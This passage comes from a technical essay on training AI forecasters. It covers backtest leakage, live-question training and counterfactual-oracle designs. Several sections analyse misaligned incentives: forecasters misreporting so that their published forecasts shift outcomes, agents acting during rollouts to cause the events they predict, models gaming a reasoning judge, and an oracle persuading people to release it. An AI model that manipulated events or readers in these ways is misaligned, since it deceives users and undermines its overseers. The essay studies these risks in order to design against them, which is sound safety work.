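El Lahib and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b different sets of pages for 93 questions from 2025. Its Brier score was 0.244 without any pages, 0.242 with only clean pages, and 0.108 with only the pages that gave strong evidence or the answer. The benefit of searching in this test therefore came from leakage. An agent that had to pick the leaked pages out of a hundred others might gain less. The team also chose questions for which a search had found the answer, so the average effect over all questions would be smaller.

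Newer questions had less leakage because their pages had less time to change. The share of pages with later information fell from 46% for questions opened in 2021 to 27% for those opened in 2025. That helps trainers who use recent events, but a search that returns ten pages would still include two or three with later information on average.

The ranking of search results can give a model hints about what will turn out to matter, even if every page is old and unedited. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020, the top results included an article about how the Electoral College works. People associate that date with American politics mainly because of the attack on the Capitol in 2021. The results of a similar search for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018 prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous during the pandemic.

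*Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) describes a system that keeps live search and filters both the short extracts in the results and the full pages that an agent opens. Paleka and colleagues describe a subtler fault in filters of this kind. Suppose an article originally predicted the wrong outcome and its publisher later corrected it. The filter removes the corrected article, so the forecaster never sees the misleading original, which it would have found at the time. The forecaster's score then looks better than it should, even though no later information has leaked.

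### A web that has stopped changing

Developers can avoid most of these problems by storing a copy of the web in advance and letting the model search only that. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) describes Bench to the Future 3, a benchmark built to improve the company's forecasting agent. It has 1,907 resolved questions, 1,515 with yes-or-no answers and 392 with numerical ones. For each question, FutureSearch collected tens of thousands of web pages before the question resolved. The server blocks any page from after the simulated date, whatever the agent requests. A wrongly dated page that gets past this block may contain later news, but it can't contain the outcome, which was still unknown when FutureSearch saved the page.

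One pass over the benchmark costs about $2,000, or about $1 per forecast with a leading model. At that price, a training pass with eight rollouts per question would cost about $15,000, though a smaller model would be much cheaper. The benchmark lets FutureSearch test a change to its agent within hours, on the same questions and pages as every earlier version. FutureSearch compares two versions question by question, so differences in difficulty between questions don't affect the comparison. Its agent beat the best competitor in the test by 0.010, give or take 0.003. Halving that margin of error would take four times as many questions.

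FutureSearch reports that its backtests rank forecasters in much the same order as live questions do, but leakage that helped every forecaster equally would inflate all the scores without changing the order. A developer who tests many versions on the same questions can also end up with one that merely suits those questions, so FutureSearch uses live tournaments as its final check. A frozen copy of the web also cannot remove what a model learned in pretraining, so a newer model that has read about the events has an unfair advantage over an older one that has not.

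The ranking of stored pages can leak later information, just as the pages themselves can. According to *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026), the previous edition of FutureSearch's benchmark ordered its results by a live Google search, then dropped the pages outside its stored collection. The benchmark's developers acknowledge that this can move pages to the top because of later events. Anyone training on the new edition should check how it orders results.

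*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* describes an archive that ranks pages by matching words. Even its statistics on how common each word is come only from documents older than the simulated date. For a simulated date of 1 July 2026, the archive has about 20.1 million news pages and the last version of each of 684 Wikipedia articles from before that date. It selects news pages by the date a crawler saved them, which is safer than using the publication date because nobody can edit a saved copy.

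Agents with programming tools need further restrictions. *FutureSim* (2026) gives its agents a collection of 7.36 million news articles and lets them run commands on the computer that holds it. It therefore blocks web access and stops the agents from reading any folder with articles published after the simulated date.

### Questions that reveal their answers by having resolved

A backtest can reveal an answer simply by including the question. The question "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" can resolve yes at any time, but it cannot resolve no until 2036. If it is in a set of resolved questions before then, the answer must be yes. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with a visitor from 2035 who asks whether people will find alien life before 2040 and already knows the answer. That answer must also be yes, because nobody in 2035 could know that it was no.

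Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in a dataset by Halawi and colleagues (2024) had resolved early in this way. They also found that at least 10% of the questions in a dataset by Tao and colleagues (2025) were trivial to answer for anyone who knew when they had resolved. Knowing when a question resolved can also reveal that the answer is no. For example, a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100 could only have resolved by 2025 if the answer was no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026.

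In training, the model learns this pattern from the rewards, without having to work it out. Suppose developers have 100 questions about whether various events will happen before 2036, and ten of the events have happened so far. If they keep only resolved questions, they have ten, all with the answer yes. The model learns to forecast 100% whenever the deadline is far away. If 30 of the 100 events eventually happen, forecasting 100% on every question would give an average loss of 0.70, compared with 0.21 for forecasting 30%.

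The remedy is to use a question only once developers could have confirmed any of its possible answers. For a question with a deadline, that usually means waiting for the deadline even if the event has already happened. This leaves even fewer long-range questions, which were already scarce.

Questions written from news articles can reveal their answers in other ways. If a company shuts down early in 2025, newspapers write less about it afterwards, so a language model is unlikely to generate a question about its autumn revenue. A forecaster in 2024 could well have asked that question. A model trained on questions from the news may therefore have too few examples of failed companies and underestimate how often companies fail.

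To find out how much a question's wording reveals about its answer, Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on the questions without any evidence. On four-option questions that they generated from news articles, it chose the right answer 55% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On yes-or-no questions for which guessing would get 50%, it scored 55% on Metaculus and 59% on Manifold. Part of its advantage over guessing comes from some kinds of event being more common than others, rather than from leakage. The test takes little compute, and a very high score would be a sign that a forecaster could earn its rewards without reading the evidence.

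### Training questions that reveal later answers

Each update can teach the model something about the event it has just forecast. Paleka and colleagues describe a model that trains on who won an election and then has to forecast the primaries that came before it. Even a perfect filter on the second question's evidence would not help, because the model has already learned who the candidate was.

A strict trainer would use a question only if its simulated forecast date was no earlier than the latest outcome the model had already trained on. This would leave few usable dates when forecasts are long. With 30-day forecasts between March and May, the model could train only on questions dated 1 March, then 31 March, then 30 April. The trainer would also have to combine all the questions for each date in a single update. Keeping only one question about each event would be less restrictive, though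 the outcome of one event could still reveal something about the outcome of a related one.

The damage may be small in practice. OpenForecaster did about as well after training in random order as in date order, and it was tested on later questions, where this kind of leakage could not help. Applying the strict rule to the test has little downside, and Turtel and colleagues did so.

### A leak that came to light a year later

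Levy rewarded models for matching Polymarket's current price, so the evidence given to them could not include that price. A language model with web access wrote a short and a long news summary for each of the 512 questions. Levy finished the thesis in October 2025 and reported in a note dated 25 October 2026 that one of the 1,024 summaries contained the exact price and seven contained a figure close to it.

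Levy also calculated how much the leaked prices could have changed the results. The lowest possible reward on a question was −5, so one leaked price could change a model's score on that question by at most 5. Four of the leaked prices were in the short summaries, which Levy used for the main results, so they could change the average over 512 questions by at most 5 × 4/512, or about 0.04. The trained models had beaten Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which read the same summaries, by 0.2 to 0.3. Levy used only the last 128 questions for validation. If the reported scores come from those alone, and all four leaks affected those questions, the limit rises to about 0.16, which is still smaller than the trained models' lead.

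Levy rejects another accusation of leakage. One question asked whether a ceasefire between Israel and Iran would break by 11 July 2025, and some readers objected that its summary dated from October 2025. But Levy had also collected the market price in October, and the model's task was to match that price, so the summary contained nothing from after the forecast. The summary wrongly reported that the ceasefire had broken, and the model answered 100% when the market price was 0.6%.

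### Why scores before and after the cutoff are not enough

Levy could limit the possible damage because the leaked prices were visible in the summaries. Developers can't read a model's memory in the same way, so they compare its scores on events from before and after its knowledge cutoff. They treat a drop after the cutoff as a sign that the model remembered the earlier answers. Zhang and Stadie (2026) show in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that this comparison cannot distinguish leakage from legitimate knowledge that is more recent.

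Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models on questions from ForecastBench, a public benchmark. They used only questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none of the models could have memorised the answers. Yet four of the five did significantly better on the earlier half of their questions, by 0.044 to 0.061 on the Brier scale relative to the crowd's forecasts. The usual comparison would have wrongly indicated leakage in all four. More likely, the models' knowledge became less useful as the events got further from their cutoffs. When Zhang and Stadie tested all five on the same short period, the differences shrank to between 0.001 and 0.017, and none was significant.

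Suppose a model's average loss is 0.15 on questions from before its cutoff and 0.20 on questions from after it. These scores don't show how much leakage lowered the first one. Without leakage, the loss before the cutoff might still have been 0.15, because the model's knowledge of that period was fresher. It might have been 0.20, in which case leakage lowered it by 0.05, or it might have been 0.30, if the earlier questions were harder for the model. Testing more questions would measure the 0.15 more precisely, but would not show what the loss would have been without leakage. For the same reason, equal scores before and after the cutoff don't show that a backtest is free of leakage.

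Developers therefore need information from outside the backtest, such as an accurate cutoff date. Legitimate knowledge should fade gradually as events get later, while memorised outcomes stop at the cutoff, so a sudden rise in the loss at that date is a sign of leakage. This check measures leakage only near the cutoff. It can miss some even there, because journalists and websites had little time to write about the latest events and the training text contains few reports of them.

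A control model can be used to measure leakage over a longer period if its cutoff comes before all of the questions, so that its training data cannot contain the answers. Suppose the tested model's loss rises by 0.08 between the earlier and later questions, while the control's rises by 0.03. The control's rise cannot come from leakage. If legitimate knowledge became less useful by the same amount for both models, then leakage lowered the tested model's loss on the earlier questions by the remaining 0.05, and adding this to the measured loss on those questions corrects it.

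The two models' knowledge must fade at a similar rate, though the models need not be equally good. Zhang and Stadie found no significant leakage in a Qwen3.5 model when they used GPT-5 as the control, but the estimate rose to 0.055 when they used the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. A poorly chosen control can therefore make a model appear to have leakage when it has none.

### Why a partial leak earns most of the reward

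Zhang and Stadie also work out how much the score gains when a model only partly remembers an outcome. Let h be the forecast it would make without leakage and y the outcome, and suppose the leaked information pulls the forecast a fraction w of the way from h to y:

p = (1 − w)h + wy.

The remaining error is (1 − w)(h − y), so the Brier loss is (1 − w)² times what it would have been. Leakage has removed a share of the loss equal to

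1 − (1 − w)² = w(2 − w).

For example, suppose the honest forecast is 30% and the event happens:

| Pull towards the outcome (w) | Forecast | Brier loss | Share of the loss removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 19% |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.12 | 75% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 100% |

If a model moves its forecast halfway from what it would have predicted without leaked information to the remembered outcome, it gets 75% of the Brier score improvement it would get by moving all the way. When the training reward is based on the Brier score, a model can thus earn most of the reward for remembering an answer while its forecasts still look suitably uncertain. The improvement also depends on how wrong the forecast would have been without the leak. If that forecast was 95% and the event happened, the loss was only 0.0025, and even perfect memory could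 not reduce it by more than that. Leakage therefore inflates scores most on surprising outcomes, which also best distinguish good forecasters from poor ones.

To check this, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of a Qwen model on text that included news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions. The text was the same for both copies, except that only the first copy's documents stated the outcomes. One document about a question improved the first copy's Brier score on that question by about 0.01, and 64 documents improved it by 0.063. With 64 documents, the gain was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth. The formula matched most of the results but overestimated the gain on the hardest questions.

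The experiment also showed a weakness in the cutoff method. The first copy's loss jumped by 0.052 at the artificial cutoff, about twice the average gain of 0.024 from the planted documents. Since 83% of the outcomes in those documents were no, the model had become more inclined to forecast no on everything, which made its forecasts worse on the later questions, where yes was more common. A jump at the cutoff therefore measures the total effect of contamination, including any harm to later forecasts, and developers should not simply subtract it from a score.

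### What the tests found in leading models

Zhang and Stadie compared DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi-K2.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 each with models whose cutoffs were later than any of the dates tested, and found no significant jump at any of the four models' cutoffs. They also found no significant leakage when they compared five models, including the Qwen3.5 model, with GPT-5 as the control, although the ordinary before-and-after comparison had shown a drop in all five.

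They did find one sign of leakage, in GPT-5.5, when they compared its forecasts with those that two related models, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5.1, had made before the outcomes were known. GPT-5.5's advantage over these models fell by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff, with a 95% interval from 0.057 to 0.124. This is fairly strong evidence, but it rests on only 60 questions from before the cutoff, and the comparison with unrelated models showed a smaller, non-significant drop of 0.034. To check the method, they applied it to programming problems, where earlier work had documented contamination. They found jumps for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at their own cutoffs and at no other dates.

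These methods assume that the model has no search tools and hasn't been trained on events after its cutoff. Forecasting training breaks the second condition, so a developer should test the model before that training begins. The tests could reliably detect only effects of about 0.05 to 0.11, so a result of no significant leakage doesn't rule out smaller effects. Training on 10,000 Polymarket questions improved the Brier score of Turtel and colleagues' model by 0.016. Leakage worth 0.04 would be more than twice that improvement, and these tests could easily miss it.

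## Moving to live questions

Developers who can't trust their backtests can have the model forecast live questions, then train it on the outcomes once they are known. These outcomes can't leak, but each forecast now comes before the event it is scored on, so it could influence that event.

### How far backtests differ from live results

In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) measured how much leakage inflates a backtest. They saved what commercial search services returned for 150 prediction-market questions while the questions were still open. After the markets had settled, they repeated two searches for each of 60 questions, using the services' own filters to exclude later pages. A check for leakage found that the repeated results all but stated the outcome for 92% of the questions with Exa, 60% with Tavily and 43% with Serper. The same check flagged 10% of the questions when applied to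 the results saved earlier, mostly because the information was already public or the check was wrong.

Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash then forecast the questions, with a Brier score of 0.224 using Tavily's saved results, 0.137 using Tavily's repeated results and 0.080 using Exa's. On the full set of questions, the model scored 0.218 with saved evidence, while the market scored 0.176. A backtest that relied on Exa's filter would therefore have made the model appear to beat the market easily when it actually trails it.

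Stricter filters remove most of this advantage. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* reports that five models' scores on 61 past questions fell by 25 to 37 points out of 100 once a language model removed later information from the search results. The filtered scores correlated strongly with scores on FutureX, a live benchmark.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FinForesight*, compared backtests with live results more directly. Three models forecast American companies' results and share prices for a past week after the models' knowledge cutoffs and for a week still to come. With ordinary search, the scores for the two weeks differed by 0.120 on average and were usually higher for the past week. Blocking pages dated after the simulated forecast date cut the difference to 0.062. Adding a language model that rejected later or doubtful content cut it to 0.029,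 which is small compared with live scores of 0.58 to 0.86 on two of the tasks. The last reduction may be partly misleading, because a filter that also rejects harmless pages lowers the backtest score even without leakage. One week may also have been harder to forecast than the other.

Claims that AI forecasters match the best human forecasters rest mostly on backtests, and live tests have not reliably confirmed them. In four quarterly tournaments, Metaculus's team of professional forecasters scored better than a team of bots every time, although the difference was not statistically significant in one quarter. FutureSearch calls its record against people mixed. The professionals beat its bot in earlier seasons, but on the live benchmark ForecastBench the bot scores better than the median superforecaster, someone with an exceptional forecasting record.

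Developers can prevent search leakage without grading live forecasts if they save the evidence while the questions are open. Tao and colleagues collected new search results every two days until shortly before each event, and models read them only after the outcome was known. The models therefore forecast after the event, as the safeguard requires, using evidence collected before it. FutureSearch's frozen copies of the web work similarly. Developers still have to wait for each batch of questions to resolve, and the model must be older than the outcomes.

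But a saved collection cannot return pages that nobody saved, and models may have a lot to gain from searching better. Tao and colleagues examined the cases where models trailed the market furthest. A language model that knew the outcomes attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to public information the models had not seen as to information they had misread. Changing the search service changed one model's Brier score by up to 0.043, while four models given the same evidence scored within 0.027 of one another.

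Agents can also practise searching when they train on resolved questions, as they do in the training runs of Afifi and colleagues and in *Forecast-Dojo*. Live questions add practice on the unfiltered web that the agent will use after release, and a steady supply of new events.

### A daily cycle of forecasts and outcomes

The most complete example of live training is *FutureWorld*. Its developers believe it is the first open system in which agents learn directly from the outcomes of their own forecasts about the future. Every day it collects upcoming events from 72 websites and turns them into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be 84–85°F on a given date. A language model removes questions that are unsafe, trivial or impossible to check, leaving about 2,050 on a typical day. The system then groups similar questions and picks 500 varied ones from the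 groups.

At eight in the evening the agent receives the 500 questions, all due to resolve the next day. It attempts each one four times, searching the web at least once per attempt, and the system stores the rollouts. At half past eight the next evening, the system looks up the outcomes, adds the Brier reward to each stored rollout, and updates the model. A rollout without a valid probability gets −1. The update applies to the text the model wrote, including its search queries, but not to the pages it retrieved.

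The developers trained three open models, with 3, 4 and 8 billion parameters, for eight days. They then tested the original models and every daily checkpoint on the same 500 questions on the same day. Accuracy and Brier scores generally improved from one checkpoint to the next, and calibration error fell. The developers present these results in charts without exact figures. The trained models also improved on a separate benchmark that includes multiple-choice and numerical questions, and some sometimes beat GPT-5.4 with web search.

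These results suggest that small models can learn from next-day outcomes. The experiment had no comparison group trained on resolved questions, so it doesn't show whether live training works better. The agents could also look up the odds on Polymarket and similar sites, so some of the improvement may have come from learning to find and copy those odds.

Over five days of observation, the system could not find the outcomes of an average of 35.65% of questions. Some websites published late, and some events may have been postponed or cancelled. The system discards these questions, which leaves about 322 of the 500 each day. At that rate, eight days of training would use roughly 2,600 questions, and collecting the 10,000 that Turtel and colleagues started with would take about 31 days. Looking up the missing outcomes again later would recover some of them. The developers already allow an extra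 day on their separate benchmark for this reason.

The cycle is fast because every question resolves within about a day. With 30-day questions, the first update would come a month after the first forecasts. Updates could then continue daily, but each would use rollouts from a month-old version of the model. The current model might search or reason differently, so the update would be less useful.

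The paper doesn't discuss whether forecasts could influence events. The risk in this experiment was probably negligible, because the paper doesn't describe anyone publishing the forecasts, the agents' only tool is search, and any readers would have had only a day to react. But the system would reward influence if people began reading its stored forecasts.

### What would reopen the channel

The most direct way to let forecasts influence outcomes again is to publish or sell them before the questions resolve. Even a small audience can be enough. If one bank decides whether to extend a parts supplier's loan, a private forecast sold to that bank can affect the supplier more than a public one that thousands of other people read. Forecasts can also affect outcomes if the developers themselves act on them.

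Trading on the forecasts can also influence events, because trades can move a market's odds and people who could affect the event may be watching them. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) describes an agent that ran on a live Polymarket account. It also mentions an experiment in which six leading models each traded with $10,000 for 57 days on Kalshi, another prediction market.

If developers reward the agent for its profits, it also gains a direct stake in the outcome. Suppose it buys 1,000 contracts that each pay $1 if the supplier defaults. Every percentage point added to the probability of default raises the expected value of those contracts by $10, however accurate the agent's forecast was. According to *Beyond Forecasting*, large-scale training on live markets is infeasible because every experiment costs real money and takes days to resolve. Developers could still use trading profits to choose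 between finished models.

An agent may also be able to influence the event during a rollout, before it submits a forecast. For example, an agent that can fill in web forms could sign a petition whose signature count it has to predict. One that can send messages could contact the people who will decide the outcome. Keeping the forecasts secret would not prevent either. An agent that can only search has far fewer opportunities, so developers who move to live questions should check every tool that can send information out.

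### When several rollouts share one outcome

If the developers of a live training run publish forecasts, whether training rewards influence depends partly on how they compare the rollouts' rewards. The following calculation is original, and nobody has tested it in a training run.

The model makes n forecasts of the risk that a supplier will default, and the developers publish one of them at random. If the published forecast is p, the probability of default is a + sp. In the opening example, a was 0.12 and s was 0.4. Averaged over the random choice, the probability of default is

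m = a + s × (the group's average forecast).

Since all the rollouts are graded on the same outcome, a rollout that forecast pᵢ has an expected Brier loss of

m(1 − m) + (pᵢ − m)².

The first term is the unpredictability that reporting 0 reduced in the opening example. Here it is the same for every rollout in the group, so it cancels when the trainer subtracts the group's average reward, leaving each forecast's distance from m.

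The table compares pairs of rollouts under this method with the same forecasts when each is the only forecast on its question.

| Two forecasts | Probability of default, averaged over which one the developers publish | Better forecast when both share an outcome | Better forecast when each is published and graded alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 and 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.15 and 0.25 | 0.20 | Neither | 0.15 |
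| 0.25 and 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With a shared outcome, training moves low forecasts up and high forecasts down until they reach the self-fulfilling forecast, a/(1 − s) = 0.20. If the rest of the group forecasts 0.20, a rollout that forecasts anything else will score worse than the others on average.

A forecast graded alone has no group to compare with, so the trainer might subtract a fixed baseline instead, such as the average reward on earlier questions. The forecast then gets full credit for making the default more predictable, and training pushes it towards 0. If a trainer uses several rollouts with a fixed baseline, the developers publish each one only 1/n of the time, so it gets 1/n of that credit. The forecasts settle where

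m − p = (s/n)(½ − p),

or at 0 if the solution is negative. With one rollout, this is the condition that Oesterheld and colleagues' analysis gives for the best-scoring report.

| How the trainer grades the supplier forecast | Where the forecast settles |
|---|---|
| One rollout, fixed baseline | 0 |
| Two rollouts, fixed baseline | 0.05 |
| Four rollouts, fixed baseline | 0.14 |
| Eight rollouts, fixed baseline | 0.17 |
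| Two or more rollouts, group average subtracted | 0.20 |

The calculation assumes that the rollouts' forecasts differ only slightly and are spread evenly around their average. A lopsided spread would change the result somewhat. It also assumes that the probability of default rises linearly with the published forecast, by less than one percentage point per point. The bank run is different because it has several self-fulfilling forecasts. Group comparison would move the newspaper's forecast to 10% if it started below 60%, and to 90% if it started above. Group comparison would therefore remove the reward for reporting 100%, but training could still settle on a forecast that causes a run.

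Choosing at random which forecast to publish matters when readers react strongly. Suppose a rollout has information that the developers will publish its forecast, and the rest of the group forecasts 0.20. If s is above 0.5, an extreme report can shift the event's probability so much that the report ends up closer to the new probability than the other forecasts are. The rollout then scores better than the rest of the group even though it misreported. If the rollouts have no information about which forecast the developers will publish, misreporting in this way brings no advantage in the supplier example.

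The trainer must also leave out the step in standard GRPO that divides the rewards by their spread, because it pushes forecasts of unlikely events towards 0 even if nobody reads them. *FutureWorld* uses GRPO but does not specify whether it includes this division. A developer who saw live forecasts drifting to 0 could not immediately tell whether influence or the division was the cause. Comparing them with unpublished forecasts on similar questions would help, because only the division could cause the drift there.

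Finally, group comparison does not help if the agent can act during a rollout. Suppose one of eight agents raises an event's probability from 20% to 90% and then forecasts 90%. The other seven, unaware of this, forecast 20%. The first agent has an expected loss of 0.09 and the others 0.58. All eight are scored on the same outcome, but only the first anticipated the change, so training strongly reinforces what it did.

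### Choosing a version by its tournament results

Developers can use live results, such as tournament rankings, to choose which model to keep. FutureSearch uses live tournaments as its final check, and its post puts its agent first among 163 bots in Metaculus's Summer 2026 tournament. If people can read the tournament forecasts while the questions are still open, a version that influences events may rank higher.

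Whether that can happen depends on when the tournament reveals the forecasts. FutureSearch doesn't state what its tournaments do, so a developer has to check the rules of each one. The forecasts have to stay hidden until the question resolves, and the developer must not publish them or use them elsewhere before then. Hiding them only until the question closes is not enough, because closing only stops new forecasts. For example, forecasting on one of FutureSearch's questions, about the level of norovirus in American wastewater on 1 August 2026, had closed while the outcome was still unknown. If a tournament reveals forecasts at that point, readers can still act on them.

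A single tournament is unlikely to select strongly for influence. FutureSearch's margin of error was 0.003 on 1,810 past questions, and it would be about 0.007 on 300 questions, roughly a tournament season. In the supplier example, reporting 0 has an advantage of 0.04 over the honest forecast. To gain an average lead of 0.007 this way, a bot would need nearly a fifth of the season's questions to be as easy to influence as the supplier's default, which seems implausible if it has few readers.

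Selection can still favor influence when no version is a statistically clear winner. If developers always keep the version with the best live score, even a small advantage from influencing events makes a version slightly more likely to be kept, and the effect can build up over many seasons. Customers add to the effect if they choose the forecaster with the best public record, because that forecaster gains readers and therefore more influence.

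Developers can still use a tournament to measure a version they have already chosen using resolved questions, as long as they don't replace it because of poor results. If forecasts were sealed, developers could also use live results to choose a version.

### Rewards that arrive before the outcome

Waiting for outcomes becomes impractical when questions take months to resolve. One alternative is to reward the model's reasoning. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent on open questions without using the outcomes. A language model judged each stage of the agent's research on criteria such as whether the searches were relevant and whether the evidence supported the probability. Serious faults, such as invented facts, received a reward of −1.

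Influencing an event doesn't increase the agent's reward under this method, because the reward doesn't depend on the outcome. The agent can instead increase its reward by writing reasoning that appeals to the judge, even if its forecasts don't improve. Chai and colleagues defend the approach with a test of 150 attempts at 30 live questions. Attempts with reasoning errors were correct about as often as those without. They conclude that outcomes are weak evidence of the quality of reasoning. The result could also mean that the errors the judge penalises have little effect on accuracy.

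On 126 later Polymarket questions, the original model had a Brier score of 0.221. Giving it a tool for summarising its research as it went improved the score to 0.193, and training it on examples of how to use the tool improved the score to 0.162. Training with the judge's rewards then brought the score to 0.147 with one reinforcement learning method and 0.160 with another. Most of the improvement came before the judge's rewards were used, and 126 questions are too few to be confident about how much the rewards contributed.

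A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposes a different shortcut that still uses the outcome in the end. Arun, in *Recursive forecasting*, considers a model that cares only about rewards that arrive soon. Asked about an election three months away, it might give an answer that looks impressive now instead of one that will prove accurate. Arun's solution is to split the long forecast into a chain of short ones:

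1. On 7 August, the model predicts what it will forecast on 7 September.
2. On 7 September, it predicts what it will forecast on 7 October. Developers use this answer to grade the August one.
3. On 7 October, it forecasts the election itself, and developers use this to grade the September answer.
4. On 7 November, the result is known, and developers use it to grade the October forecast.

Each answer now gets its reward within a month. The method resembles temporal-difference learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning in which the next estimate is the target for the current one. The last step is essential, because without it the model could give any answers that agreed with one another. The model also has to believe that the developers will carry out the whole procedure.

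Errors can build up along the chain. Suppose the model adds two percentage points of optimism at each step and predicts that it will do the same at later steps. Over three steps, this makes the first forecast six points too high. Arun expects training to correct this quickly, because each biased answer is penalised when the next one arrives.

Arun recommends the method only for events that the forecasts barely affect. In Arun's example of what could go wrong, several AI companies ask a forecaster whether their competitors will stay cautious. It predicts that most will speed up, so each company speeds up and the forecast comes true. Arun adds that the problem could be much harder to handle if the AI also acts in the world between forecasts.

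The proposal sets no rule about who may read the intermediate forecasts, and this affects what the rewards encourage. In the supplier example, suppose lenders read the first forecast, p, while the later ones stay hidden. If no news arrives before the second forecast, an accurate model will report 0.12 + 0.4p. The first forecast matches this only if p is 0.20, so the honest answer scores best. News makes the second forecast harder to predict, so the model is again rewarded for a first forecast that makes the default less likely and therefore more predictable. If the news resolves a tenth of the uncertainty about the default, the best first report is about 0.165. If it resolves about half or more, the best report is 0. Short steps therefore weaken the incentive but don't remove it, because less news arrives between forecasts.

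The model itself may also read its earlier forecasts. If the September model sees the August answer, it can repeat it and give the August model a perfect reward, however poor the forecast was. Developers can keep earlier answers out of the prompt, but a model that searches the web could still find any they published.

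## Withholding live forecasts until the questions resolve

A live forecast can influence its own score only if somebody acts on it before the question resolves. Developers can therefore train on live questions if they seal the forecasts they grade, so that nobody reads or acts on them before the questions resolve. But a forecaster is useless if all its forecasts are sealed. Developers have to seal some and publish the rest, and the model must not be able to tell in advance which forecasts will be sealed.

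### An oracle that earns rewards only for hidden answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, call this design a counterfactual oracle. It handles each question in four steps:

1. The model submits its answer.
2. A random draw decides whether to hide the answer.
3. If the draw hides it, nobody reads it. An automated system waits for the outcome, scores the answer and gives the model that score as its reward.
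4. If the draw does not hide it, the model gets a reward of 0 and its run ends. Only then do people read the answer.

The reward is

R = I × S(F, o),

where F is what the model has to forecast, o is its answer and S is a proper scoring rule. I is 1 if the draw hides the answer and 0 if it doesn't.

Manipulating readers gains the model nothing, because whenever there are readers the reward is 0. Whenever the reward depends on the answer, there are no readers, so

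P(event | hidden, answer) = P(event | hidden).

The probability no longer depends on what the model reports, as a proper scoring rule requires. In the supplier example, the risk of default is 20% if no lender reads the forecast. If the draw seals one forecast in ten, an honest report of 20% has an expected reward of 0.1 × −0.16 = −0.016, compared with 0.1 × −0.20 = −0.020 for a report of 0. Lenders who read the report of 0 would still relax and make default less likely, but this would not increase the model's reward.

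Armstrong and O'Rourke deliberately make pessimistic assumptions. Their oracle has unlimited ability, and at least one possible answer would persuade people to release it from confinement. Even so, the oracle has no incentive to give that answer if it maximizes only its reward for the current question and cannot tamper with the scoring system.

With a Brier reward, sealed forecasts earn between −1 and 0, so the 0 that a published forecast gets in step 4 is the best possible reward, however inaccurate the forecast. A model that could affect the draw would do best by having every forecast published, so the developer must run the draw where the model cannot affect it. The zeros also add noise to training, because an update that compares rewards would reinforce published forecasts, good or bad. The noise averages out over many random draws, but leaving published forecasts out of the update is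 simpler.

The draw also has to cover every forecast on a question. If developers sealed three of four rollouts and published the fourth, readers could still change the outcome that all four share. For a similar reason, Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against hiding one oracle's answer and then putting the same question to a second oracle. The first oracle might expect this and predict what will happen after people read the second one's answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow one draw to cover several questions, with the scores added together, which would suit a group of questions about the same bank.

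They tried the design on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. Each company had a hidden profit between 0 and 25, which it earned if nobody saw the forecast. If the forecast was public, the company earned 70% of its hidden profit plus 60% of the forecast. A company with a hidden profit of 6 therefore earned 7.8 if the public forecast was 6, while a public forecast of 10.5 would have been self-fulfilling. The network learned only from hidden forecasts, and its error on those fell to zero. It still made errors on public forecasts because it kept predicting the hidden profit.

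### What random selection adds

Wei Dai's post on counterfactual oracles translates the design into four features of a machine learning system:

- **Supervised training.** The model's output goes only to a program that measures its distance from the right answer.
- **Independent labels.** The model's answer has no influence on the outcome used to grade it, although people may look at the question.
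- **Online learning.** The model keeps learning after its release and can adapt as the world changes.
- **Random selection.** The training questions are a random sample of the questions that the model answers.

Forecasters trained by reinforcement learning still need access controls that keep a rollout away from the grader, even when their forecasts are sealed until the questions resolve. Resolved questions provide independent labels, but they cannot provide a random sample of the questions that users ask.

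In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Paul Christiano notes that developers usually collect data, train a system and then deploy it. The data may go out of date, or contain patterns that do not hold in use. His remedy is to choose training cases at random from those the system handles in use, and only after the system has answered them. If the system cannot predict which cases will be chosen, there can be no noticeable difference between those cases and the rest, so a system that behaves well on the training cases must also behave well on the others. Christiano expects this to be more than most applications need, and doubts that researchers will ever have to make the choice with a cryptographic random number generator.

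For forecasters, the guarantee addresses the main weakness of resolved questions. An error-minimising forecaster answers a backtest honestly because it can tell that nobody will react to the answer, so training on resolved questions would never catch the dishonest reports it makes on live ones. If one live forecast in ten is sealed at random, the forecaster can tell only that its forecast has a 90% chance of being read. In the supplier example, reporting 0 lowers its expected loss once that chance exceeds 50%, so it reports 0. When that forecast is sealed, its average loss is 0.20 instead of the 0.16 it would get for an honest answer, and training pushes it towards honesty.

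The guarantee is statistical, so it is weak for rare behaviour. If a model misreports on one question in 1,000 and developers get about 32 sealed outcomes a day, they would see about one such case a month, while about 14 misreported forecasts reached readers. Wei Dai adds that an online learner may perform very badly while it adjusts to a change in the world. The reward favours a model that aims to do well on the current question in the case where its answer stays hidden, but training may produce a model with a different aim. He therefore considers it wrong or misleading for Armstrong and O'Rourke to describe their designs as both safe and useful.

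### What sealing costs

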